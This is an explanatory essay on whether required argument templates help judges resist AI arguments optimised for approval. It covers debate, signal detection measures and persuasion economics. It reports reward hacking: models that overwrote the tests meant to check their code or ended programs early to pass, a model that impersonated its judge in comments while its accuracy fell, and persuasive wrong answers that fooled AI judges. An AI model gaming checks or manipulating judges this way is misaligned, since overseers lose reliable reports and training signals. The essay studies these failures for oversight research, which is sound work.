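# Do mandatory argument templates make AI-generated arguments harder to game?

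## What an argument template requires and how gaming is measured

An argument template is a rule under which a judge considers an argument only if it contains certain named parts. Courts, intelligence agencies and teachers of reasoning have long imposed such rules on people. The idea now comes up for AI systems, which can argue persuasively for almost anything and which developers often train on readers' approval. The template discussed here requires an AI to include three parts with every claim: the mechanism (how the claim would come to be true), a precedent (a past case that supports it) and the weakest link (the step most likely to be wrong). The hope is that this makes the arguments harder to game, where gaming means winning acceptance by exploiting the judge's errors.

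Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, as far as anyone can tell. Surveys that compared people with and without the habit found no more arthritis among those who had it. An AI defending the false claim in free prose might write that every crack is a small shock to the joint, that small shocks add up over forty years, and that any doctor can describe an older patient with swollen fingers and a lifelong habit of knuckle cracking. This argument reads smoothly and has no obvious point to challenge.

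The template requires the same AI to give a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link. For the mechanism, it writes that each crack jolts the cartilage, which wears faster than the body can repair it. For the precedent, it writes that people whose jobs load their fingers heavily get more arthritis in their hands. For the weakest link, it writes that a crack may not load the cartilage at all, since the noise comes from a gas bubble in the joint fluid. The judge can now see that the precedent is about heavy finger work rather than knuckle cracking, and can ask a physiologist whether a crack loads the cartilage.

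But the entries also make the argument look well researched. A judge in a hurry who sees a mechanism, a precedent and an admission of doubt may trust the claim more than before. The AI also chose which weakness to admit. It could have seemed candid without conceding anything by writing that nobody knows how many years of cracking it takes to cause the damage.

The best-known precursor of such templates is *The Uses of Argument* (1958), in which the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out six parts of an argument with courtroom reasoning in mind. The claim is what is being argued, here that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. The grounds are the evidence for it, here that older patients with the habit have swollen fingers. The warrant is the rule, often unstated, that connects the evidence to the claim, here that a habit common among the sick probably helped to make them sick. Backing supports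 the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim ("probably", "in people who crack daily"), and a rebuttal names the conditions under which the claim fails, for instance if people without the habit have swollen fingers just as often. Writing out the warrant often exposes a bad argument. The mechanism roughly corresponds to Toulmin's warrant, and the weakest link to his rebuttal. Toulmin meant his layout for analysing arguments, though, while a template requires an argument to follow a layout before it is accepted.

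Toulmin's scheme is already used with language models. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built software in which a model sorts the contents of documents into the six roles and a person accepts or rejects its proposals. They tried it on four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, but did not measure whether anyone judged claims more accurately. The participants distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which depends on such things as its authority, credibility and recency. This distinction matters for any template, because filling in a precedent box establishes only the role of the evidence.

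### Present, checked, or costly to get wrong

Templates differ a good deal in what they enforce, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people thinking of rules that differ in strictness.

The weakest rule requires only that the part be present. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a language for AI agents that do science, has a rule close to this. An argument must contain the support that its stated rule of inference requires before the system weighs the argument against objections, and a claim with no complete argument behind it is labelled "gap". The paper states that passing these checks does not make the measurements accurate or the claim true. A presence rule is also easy for a language model to satisfy. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which two experts found 61.7 per cent of the warrants written by GPT-4, by now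 a very old model, acceptable, against 45.5 per cent of those written by people.

A stronger rule requires someone to check the part. In the knuckle example, a judge would look into the workers with arthritic hands and find that nobody had asked whether they cracked their knuckles. Some borderline rules make checking possible without requiring it. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs its AI to attach the source's address to any evidence it highlights.

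Mori and colleagues tried to measure what checking adds, using scientists' peer-review comments. One score was the share of a reviewer's claims that had any evidence attached. For another, a language model wrote out the missing warrant between claim and evidence, and a second model rated how plausible that warrant was. The researchers compared both scores with human ratings of how well the reviewer had backed up the comments, which measure opinion rather than truth. With the check, the rank correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.69 on a set of 50 reviews, and from 0.10 to 0.18 on a set of 509. But when the researchers replaced the model's ratings with random numbers, the typical correlation on the smaller set was 0.68, so almost none of that gain came from the quality of the check. On the larger set, random numbers gave a correlation of only 0.09, but a simple measure of how similar claim and evidence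 were in meaning did as well as the rated warrants.

The strongest rule penalizes a failed check, so the AI would lose the argument, or lose points in training, for offering a precedent that does not fit. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) shows how a designer might set the points. Its scheme for training models on mathematics gives up to 0.75 points for keeping to the required layout and 1.0 for the right answer, so a perfectly laid-out wrong answer earns less than a right answer alone. The stated purpose is to prevent "mere template compliance". This works because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Most of the claims on which people would like an AI's advice have no known solution, so someone has to find out whether the precedent is real and then decide how large the penalty for a bad one should be.

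### Judges, debates and training on approval

The judge is the person or model that reads the argument and decides whether to accept its claim. Researchers mostly study judges who know less than the AI, because they expect people to be in that position. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar technologies to judges who were either members of the public or less capable models.

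They used two set-ups common in this field. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer unopposed. The judge could question the consultant, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person sees one side of the case and approves it or does not. In debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge, or one criticises the other's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer the version with a critic, which is free to agree with the answer. They also let the consultant defend an answer it worked out itself, because a consultant assigned a position it would not endorse is a weak comparison. An argument template could be used in any of these settings, which is one reason to separate its effect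 from that of having an opponent.

When there is no answer key, developers train a model on a judge's approval. The model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With human judges this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with a model as judge, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For example, in the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model voted eight times on each solution to a maths problem, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The term "optimisation pressure" covers both this kind of training and the simpler practice of generating a batch of arguments and keeping the one the judge likes best.

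The characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that in programming tasks, models have overwritten the tests that were supposed to check their code, or ended the program early to get a pass. When a judge scores a written argument, the model can exploit the judge instead. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of their model with no critic present, and it began inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell.

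### Telling true claims from false ones

Suppose a template goes into use and the judge starts rejecting more false claims. That sounds like success, but a judge who had merely become grumpier would do the same, and would reject more true claims as well. Separating the two effects takes two numbers. Let H be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F the share of false claims that the judge accepts. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems such as reading radar screens, combines them as follows:

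d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that every argument leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, that true claims leave stronger impressions on average, and that the judge accepts any claim whose impression exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from true and false claims, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is negative for a judge inclined to accept and positive for one inclined to reject. The formulas also assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which is never exactly right but usually introduces little error.

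Here are invented figures for a judge reading free prose and for the same judge under two different templates.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts if half the claims are true | Correct verdicts if one in five is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 56% |
| Template A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 73% | 74% |
| Template B | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 67% | 70% |

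Both templates roughly halve the judge's acceptance of false claims, but Template A makes the judge better at telling true claims from false ones, while Template B does little more than make it stricter. A judge reading free prose could also reject more false claims by being stricter, but it would reject more true ones too. If it accepted 70 per cent of true claims, the rate under Template A, it would accept about 38 per cent of false ones, compared with 25 per cent under Template A. If it accepted 60 per cent of true claims, the rate under Template B, it would accept about 28 per cent of false ones, compared with 27 per cent under Template B.

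The last column shows why plain accuracy is an inadequate measure. Where most claims are false, Template B raises the judge's accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent, and on that figure alone it would look worth adopting. Elasky and colleagues avoid accuracy because it favours judges who lean towards one verdict. They instead report a score that gives equal weight to the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

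The opposite illusion, in which added text makes a judge more trusting, also appears in real data. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. With explanations, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in average d′. People can show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed an AI's correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with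 them, a difference well within chance. The overall score for sensible reliance still rose.

### What "harder to game" means

The arguments discussed so far have not been optimised. A template might help a judge with those but fail once training has taught the AI which precedents the judge never looks up. Testing a template therefore requires measuring d′ before and after training on the judge's approval. The template makes arguments harder to game if d′ falls by less than it does with free prose, given the same amount of training.

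*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this kind of before-and-after measurement, though without a template. A model answered school-level maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. After training, the judge accepted 91 per cent of wrong answers, up from 65 per cent, and still accepted about 96 per cent of right ones, so d′ fell from roughly 1.4 to 0.5. The errors had become more convincing, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent throughout. The set-up deliberately kept the model from reasoning at length.

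Under this definition, a template can make the judge more accurate at first and still be easier to game. Suppose the judge's d′ falls from 1.20 to 0.40 during training with Template A, and from 0.84 to 0.50 with free prose. Template A helps the judge more before training, but it is easier to game because d′ falls further. A small fall is useful only if enough d′ remains after training, since a judge who could never tell true from false has no discrimination to lose. A fair comparison therefore reports both the fall and the final d′. Kenton and colleagues similarly define reward hacking as a decline during training in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. When they handicapped their judge, they found signs that the speed of the decline mattered more than the starting level for keeping the model's answers accurate.

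### Three views and a missing experiment

One view is that templates expose false claims, because a lie has to hold up in several places at once. If the rules are strict enough to leave little "wiggle room", as the online essay *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* puts it, an AI should struggle to get high scores for both a claim and its opposite. Another view is that templates make false claims more convincing, because a capable model can fill any box and a judge takes full boxes for evidence. A third is that an argument's form matters much less than whether somebody checks it. Elasky and colleagues offer some support for this view, reporting that a critic helps only judges who treat the critic's words as claims to verify.

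Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would test these views against each other. It would use the same AI, claims and judge, with the required parts present in one condition and absent in the other, and measure d′ before and after training. *Less or More* (2025), a related study, compared structured with unstructured explanations of an AI's recommendations on very small screens. Users chose faster with structured explanations and understood the AI about equally well with either, but these results don't show whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) mentions two studies closer to the missing experiment. In one, justifications built from Toulmin's parts strengthened particular kinds of trust in a system's advice, which could be good or bad depending on whether the advice deserved it. In the other, people did better with medical explanations organised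 as arguments than with free-form text. As *PaperTrail* describes them, neither study involved an AI being trained to persuade its readers.

The nearest thing to a direct test is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They told the model to set out each maths solution in numbered steps of limited length, and penalised it when it did not. They reasoned that a weak judge could check small pieces one at a time. Instead, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, and reward hacking was worse by the end. They suspect that keeping to the format used up effort the model needed for the mathematics, but they did not study the solutions closely enough to say. The format also did not require the model to give a mechanism or a precedent, or to identify where its solution was most likely to be wrong. This is one result in one subject, and it concerns layout more than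 content.

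## The view that templates expose false claims

Someone who defends a false claim in free prose can choose what to talk about. The AI in the knuckle example could dwell on forty years of small shocks and never mention cartilage. People who favour templates want to remove this choice. If the AI must fill in all three parts of the template, it has to support the claim on three points it did not choose. This should be easier when the claim is true. For example, someone arguing that smoking causes lung cancer can point to chemicals in the smoke that damage DNA, and to the cancers that chimney sweeps got from soot.

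Tor Økland Barstad applies a version of this view to AI in *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Barstad compares a persuasive AI to a stage magician. Magicians know many tricks, but the tricks rely on far fewer techniques, and a few rules would prevent most of them. For example, the audience could require the magician to use a ball and cup they supply, use only one hand, and be filmed from several angles. The audience can impose these rules without knowing how the tricks work.

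### A short list of permitted arguments

Under Barstad's proposal, an AI submits its case as an "argument network" made of assumptions and single steps of inference. The conclusion of one step can serve as an assumption in another. A program called a scoring function then gives the network a number. In the strict version, a network scores zero if any piece fails to fit a template on a list. Barstad advises designers to decide what to allow rather than what to forbid. The list should be short, and its templates should work for any topic and leave the AI little to do except put names into slots. One toy template is "X is an A; everything that is an A is also a B; therefore X is a B", which the AI could fill with Socrates, humans and mortals.

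This is much stricter than a template with headings for a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link, because the AI can write anything under those headings.

Reviewers judge each piece by itself, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about. In the knuckle case, a reviewer might see two assumptions, that heavy loads on a joint cause arthritis and that a certain habit puts a load on a joint, followed by the conclusion that the habit causes arthritis. The second assumption omits the word "heavy", so the conclusion doesn't follow. A reader absorbed in a story about an old man's hands might miss that, but a reviewer who sees only these three lines has a good chance of catching it. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true, also relies on judging pieces of an argument.

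People would review few of the pieces, because Barstad expects each review to take up to an hour. Software would predict how various reviewers would answer, and people would test the predictions on a sample. The scoring function would give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. The score would also depend on the network's structure, such as whether the conclusion rests on one long chain of steps or has several separate lines of support. The proposal assumes software that can predict human judgements accurately and flag the cases where it can't, which Barstad admits is a lot to assume.

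### Arguing both sides

Barstad proposes measuring the rules' wiggle room to find out whether they are strict enough. Suppose an AI has to argue that 97 is not a prime number, and the only argument that counts is a pair of whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 97. These rules have no wiggle room because no such pair exists, so the AI has nothing to submit, however persuasive it is. For less clear-cut claims, the designer asks the AI to argue as well as it can for the claim and then for its negation. If both arguments get a high score, the score doesn't indicate which one is true.

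This test has an advantage over measuring d′, which requires a set of claims already known to be true or false. If two contradictory claims both get high scores, the rules have a fault, even if nobody knows which claim is right.

The three-part template does badly on this test if it requires only that the parts be present. The AI has already filled it in for the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. It could also fill it in for the opposite claim by writing that the noise comes from a gas bubble and the cartilage bears no extra load, that surveys found no more arthritis among people with the habit, and that the surveys may have missed mild cases. A fairly small change, requiring the precedent to concern the same activity as the claim, would remove much of this freedom to argue either side. The surveys of knuckle-crackers would still qualify, but the workers with arthritic hands would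 not, and the AI has no other precedent for the false claim unless it invents one.

The same change would also exclude true claims about anything new. The first doctor to suspect a new drug of causing liver damage has no precedent involving that drug. Barstad calls the range of claims an AI can successfully argue for under a set of rules the rules' "reach", and concedes that designers may have to give up some of it to reduce wiggle room. For example, rules that permit only unambiguous terms may work in mathematics and computer science but hardly anywhere else. Mathematicians already use something similar in proof checkers such as Coq, which accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Claims that a diet is healthy or a policy has worked are much harder to put in unambiguous terms.

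The test also depends on the AI trying equally hard on both sides. An AI that argued weakly for one side would make loose rules look strict. Barstad leaves the problem of ensuring equal effort "as an exercise to the reader".

The last and most important concession is that low wiggle room does not guarantee truth. A scoring function could have low wiggle room because it gives high scores only to conclusions that its designer likes. Barstad writes in *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform* that any scoring function that reliably tracks when people judge well will have low wiggle room, but one that favours wrong conclusions may have it too. This can happen without bad intent. For example, a template that required a published precedent would favour claims that researchers have had time to study, so an old mistake might pass where its recent correction failed.

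Barstad's remedy is to restrict the scoring functions too. They could use only a fixed list of general questions, such as whether a step uses an ambiguous term, and the part of the program that scores the whole network would not have access to the topic. Designers could then compare many scoring functions that meet these restrictions. If some allow a strong case only for the claim and others only for its negation, low wiggle room within each function means little. Agreement among them would be a better sign, though they could still share a bias. Barstad had future superhuman systems in mind and lists what a scoring function might consider without giving an algorithm, so the proposal still needs testing.

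### What courts keep from juries

Courts have had much longer to think about which arguments mislead people. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and relevant evidence is normally admissible. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions to this rule. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing the issues or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict hearsay or stop a lawyer from arguing that a man probably committed a theft because he is a dishonest person.

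An ideal reasoner would not need most of these exceptions. It would give each piece of evidence the weight it deserved, so hearing more relevant evidence could never make its verdicts worse on average. Rule 403 makes sense because jurors don't weigh evidence this well. Argument templates for AI rest on the same idea, and a designer could borrow the rules quite directly, either by training AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them.

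The comparison supports the general idea better than it supports any particular template. Evidence law allows anything relevant, with listed exceptions, while Barstad would forbid anything not on a list of what is allowed. A template that requires a mechanism and a precedent differs from both because it tells the AI what to include. It is closer to pleading rules, which set out what a complaint must contain before a court will hear the case. Some rules of evidence also serve purposes other than finding the truth. Attorney-client privilege, for example, excludes plenty of relevant evidence to protect the relationship between lawyers and clients. Even where the rules are meant to help juries find the truth, the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. They were also thinking of human advocates, and an AI trained on jurors' verdicts might find misleading arguments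 that no lawyer has thought of and no rule forbids.

### Five studies and a busy judge

Economists have calculated how many mistakes a judge makes under different rules of argument. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a question on which five facts bear equally, and the right answer is the one that most of them support. The facts can be thought of as five studies, so that a claim is true if at least three support it. An advocate who has read all five wants the judge to accept the claim whether or not it is true. The judge has time to read only two. The advocate cannot fake a study but can leave out unfavourable ones. Each study can either support or oppose the claim, which makes 32 possible cases, and the claim is true in 16 of them.

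Suppose the judge accepts the claim whenever the advocate produces any two supporting studies. Every true claim passes, but so do the ten false claims with exactly two supporting studies.

Now the judge divides the studies into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both of the advocate's studies to come from the same group. An advocate with a true claim has at least three supporting studies. With only two groups, at least two of those studies must share a group, so every true claim still passes. An advocate with only two supporting studies passes if both are in the same group, which happens in four of the ten cases. The judge therefore makes four mistakes instead of ten, without reading more than before.

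Adding an opponent helps further. The advocate shows one study, and the opponent, who has also read all five, replies with one that goes against the claim. The best rule of this kind accepts only certain replies. For instance, the opponent can answer study 1 only with study 2. This rule leaves three mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that leaves none. Under that rule, the advocate names three studies as supporting the claim and loses if the opponent can show that one of them does not. If the claim is true, the advocate can name three studies that support it. If it is false, at most two do, so any list of three contains one that the opponent can expose.

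| Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two supporting studies | 10 | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Two supporting studies from the same group | 4 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| One study, and one reply from an opponent | 3 | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Name three studies, and an opponent may refute one | 0 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The fall from ten mistakes to four is the best evidence for templates in this literature, because it results only from the form the argument must take. The judge gets no stricter with true claims, and nobody argues the other side. The rule works because a false claim can meet it only by luck. It would stop working if the advocate could define the groups after reading the studies, since the advocate could then put any two supporting studies in the same group. An AI that chooses which part of its argument to present as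 the weakest link has similar freedom.

The last rule looks more like the templates people propose for AI. It makes the advocate commit to several definite statements, and the claim is rejected if any of them fails. But it needs an opponent who knows as much as the advocate, so part of its success comes from the debate.

Glazer and Rubinstein chose the simplest example that would make their point, and they say they are not offering a general theory of debate. In real disputes, studies differ in quality, and it may be that no one has read them all. Most importantly, a language model can describe a study that nobody carried out, while the advocate in their example can only present a study that exists and supports the claim.

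### When silence counts against the speaker

Templates are attractive partly because they make omissions visible. Glazer and Rubinstein tried out a related idea at Tel Aviv University. They asked students to imagine arguing in public that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had proved that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good proof of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one city. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the researchers replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam for another 62 students, 78 per cent chose Brussels.

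Suppose one debater cites Bangkok to support a claim about capitals in general, and the other replies with Cairo. Manila would be equally good evidence, but choosing Cairo seems to concede that Manila supports the first debater. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that this inference need not be a fallacy, because the rules that minimize their judge's mistakes also treat some replies as stronger than others, even when all carry the same information. They describe a similar result by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker has many equally informative signals but can show only one. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order, so if the speaker shows the fifth, the listener concludes that the first four were bad.

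Precedents could work in the same way. The closest precedent for a claim about knuckle-cracking is a study of people who crack their knuckles. A study of people who stretch their finger joints in some other way might come next, and a study of workers with heavy jobs would be much further down the list. If an AI cites the study of workers, a judge who knows this order can take that as a sign that the two closer kinds of study don't support the claim.

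The classic results on silence come from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year. Both studied sellers who can prove how good their product is but do not have to. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with every level equally common. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent sellers would then average 2, so those with a 3 would gain by proving their quality too. That would lower the silent average to 1.5, and the 2s would follow. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

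If this carried over to AI, templates would hardly need enforcing. An AI with a good precedent would cite it, and the judge would treat a missing precedent as a bad one. But this depends on a few assumptions that may not hold for AI.

Buyers must first notice that information is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a market in which some consumers do not know that a product may have a harmful effect. They found that the seller is less likely to disclose the effect when there are more of these consumers. This favours templates, because a reader of free prose may never wonder about precedents but would probably notice an empty box marked "precedent".

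Buyers also have to believe that the seller has the information. If some sellers don't know how good their product is, those with a bad one can keep quiet and appear not to know either. An AI that writes "no close precedent found" could be hiding an awkward case or have failed to find one, and the judge often can't tell which.

The most important assumption is that sellers can prove what they disclose and cannot lie about it. Frechette (2017) sorts economic models of communication partly by whether claims are verifiable. They are in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, whereas in "cheap talk" models the speaker can say anything without penalty. A language model can usually fill in every field of a template. If nobody verifies the entries, they are cheap talk, and the judge will rarely see an omission to count against the argument.

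### Speakers who can lie

Glazer and Rubinstein later asked how much a listener can learn from a speaker who is free to lie. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), a job applicant describes how well he did in two earlier jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if his average performance was at least one half, but has time to interview just one former employer. Performance in each job is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the employer ignores the applicant and always checks the first job, the best available rule gets one applicant in four wrong. If the employer asks the applicant to name a job in which he scored at least two-thirds, and checks that one, the error rate falls to one in six, the lowest any rule can achieve.

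A job applicant will say whatever gets him hired, but his claims are still useful because the employer can use them to decide what to check. A required part of a template can similarly help a judge who has time to check only one thing. If the AI has to name the precedent it relies on, the judge can look up that precedent instead of researching the whole subject.

Spot checks also help. In another example from the same paper, there are three yes-or-no facts, and the listener should accept if at least two of them hold. The speaker names two facts that he says hold, and the listener checks one of them at random. If at least two facts hold, an honest speaker always passes. If only one holds, the speaker can name it along with a false one and pass half the time. On average, the listener decides wrongly in 1.5 of the eight possible cases, compared with two under the best rule without randomness.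 So a judge doesn't have to check every part of a template, as long as the AI cannot predict which part the judge will check.

When nothing can be checked, a published list of requirements may even help liars. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a man who went to a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him that she was only letting in people who were meeting a friend inside, so he said that his friend was inside. He remarked that without her help, he would not have known which lie to tell. A template gives an AI the same kind of help. In the paper's model, a fully rational speaker can always invent a story that meets the conditions, so the conditions keep out only people who are bad at inventing stories.

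In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) investigate how far a well-designed form can exploit that weakness. In their example, someone wants to identify scholars who are interested in at least two fields among law, economics and history. If she asks about each field directly, a liar passes every time once he notices that accepted applicants who say no to one field say yes to the other two. She can instead ask applicants whether they know each of three books, which cover different pairs of the fields, and accept those who answer yes to all three or to exactly one. No single answer then reveals what any other should be, and the same liar passes only half the time. A slightly cleverer liar, who sees that any two answers determine the third, still passes every time.

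The authors prove that if there are many acceptable profiles, a complex enough form can reduce a limited liar's chance of success almost to zero. But they assume that liars notice only certain patterns in the accepted answers and cannot copy any accepted answer whole. They write that the person using the form "would be helpless" against a liar who knew all the acceptable answers. An AI trained on a judge's approval is close to that liar, because it can submit thousands of completed templates and learn from each verdict.

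### How much a completed part is worth

A little probability theory puts all this together. Suppose a template has three parts, and a judge marks each as passed or failed. True arguments pass each part 90 per cent of the time and false arguments 60 per cent of the time, and for now the parts are independent, so that passing one says nothing about the chance of passing another. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a true argument gets a given result than a false one. For a pass on one part it is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and for a pass on all three it is

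(0.9 / 0.6)³ = 1.5³ ≈ 3.4

A judge who began with even odds that the claim was true should now put the chance at 3.4 / 4.4, or about 77 per cent. No part is a very good test by itself, but three together shift the odds considerably. True arguments fail a given part 10 per cent of the time and false ones 40 per cent, so an argument that passes two parts and fails the third has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.56. That result lowers the chance from 50 to 36 per cent.

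Then the AI trains on the judge's approval, and its false arguments learn to pass each part 88 per cent of the time. This is not far-fetched, since training in Zhou's experiment raised the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by about as much. The likelihood ratio for passing all three parts is now

(0.9 / 0.88)³ ≈ 1.07

and even odds move only to 52 per cent. If the judge accepts only arguments that pass every part, d′ falls from about 1.4 to about 0.14. The completed template looks just as it did before training, so a judge who hasn't noticed the change will go on believing that there is a 77 per cent chance that the claim is true.

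Adding more parts does little to fix this. At the new pass rates, a template would need 54 independent parts to bring the ratio back to about 3.4, and only about one true argument in 300 would pass them all. A part helps only while it is harder to fill for a false claim than for a true one, and that difference has to last as the AI gets better at filling it. A paragraph about a mechanism probably won't stay harder for false claims, because language models are good at writing plausible paragraphs. A precedent that a librarian can look up has a better chance, and so does a prediction that the judge can test next week.

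The calculation also assumed that the parts are independent, which is seldom realistic. If the judge marks every part mainly on how well it reads, an argument that passes one part will usually pass the others. In the extreme case, where an argument passes either all the parts or none, the second and third parts add no information. The likelihood ratio stays at 1.5 and the right estimate is 60 per cent, but a judge who treats the parts as three independent tests will still arrive at 77 per cent. The error is smaller when the parts overlap less. Suppose an argument that has passed the first part passes each of the others 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 85 per cent if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.9, and the right estimate is 65 per cent.

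Dependence between the parts can also help the judge, because a lie then has to hold up in several places. If the AI blames the arthritis on repeated jolts to the cartilage, it needs a precedent that involves repeated jolts. A precedent about steady pressure on the fingers wouldn't fit, and a false mechanism may have no suitable precedent. Suppose that false arguments that pass on mechanism then pass each remaining part only 50 per cent of the time, because the parts must agree, while true arguments still pass each part 90 per cent of the time. The ratio rises to about 4.9 and the estimate to 83 per cent. The judge has to compare the parts to get this benefit. If the judge checks them one at a time, the AI can pair a mechanism about repeated jolts with a precedent about steady pressure and pass on both.

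## The view that templates make false claims more convincing

People who distrust templates doubt that any required part is harder for a capable language model to fill in for a false claim than for a true one. They also worry that a judge will trust a claim more once every part is filled in.

Suppose a town installs brighter street lights and burglaries fall from 90 a year to 60. An AI claims that the lights cut burglary by a third. The claim is false, because burglaries also fell by a third in all the neighbouring towns, which hadn't changed their lights. The AI can still offer a mechanism, that burglars avoid streets where they might be seen, and a precedent, another town where break-ins fell after the council improved its lighting. If it had to argue that bright lights cause burglary, it could write that burglars no longer need a torch to force a window, and cite a town where break-ins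 went up. Both mechanisms are plausible, and each probably describes some burglars.

### Explanations that fit a wrong answer

Cai and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how a plausible explanation affects an AI judge. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI judges then assessed the answers. They could see the image but had no answer key. The researchers changed only the text attached to each answer.

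Some answers came with a plain justification that a model wrote after being shown the answer. Others came with the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering, or with a version of that reasoning rewritten to persuade. The rewriting used 41 techniques, ranging from expert endorsement to threats. The two controls were vacuous text, which referred to "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without mentioning anything in the image, and mismatched text, which was reasoning about a different question from the same field.

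| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The persuasive arguments worked no better than the plain justifications. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the text was did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. So watching for flattery and threats won't protect a judge from accepting wrong answers.

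The vacuous text made the judges slightly stricter, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about templates, that judges will accept an answer just because the template was filled in. To persuade these judges, the text had to support the particular answer, but a language model can easily write such text. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with no text, it accepted 36 to 39 per cent when they came with a plausible explanation and 10 per cent when they came with vacuous text.

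Knowing the subject did not fully protect judges from persuasive arguments. Cai and colleagues also wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves with 93 per cent accuracy. The judges rejected 84 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw them alone and 77 per cent when they saw them with a persuasive argument.

A further test is directly relevant to templates that make an AI point to its evidence. On a separate set of images, 12 judges rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5 per cent when they saw one. The researchers then drew a red box around the object that the answer named, and rejections fell to 50.3 per cent. The object was in the image, but for a wrong answer it was the wrong object. A precedent that exists but doesn't fit the claim could have the same effect on a judge who only checks that it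 exists.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.22 to 0.50. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous text, so the content of the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

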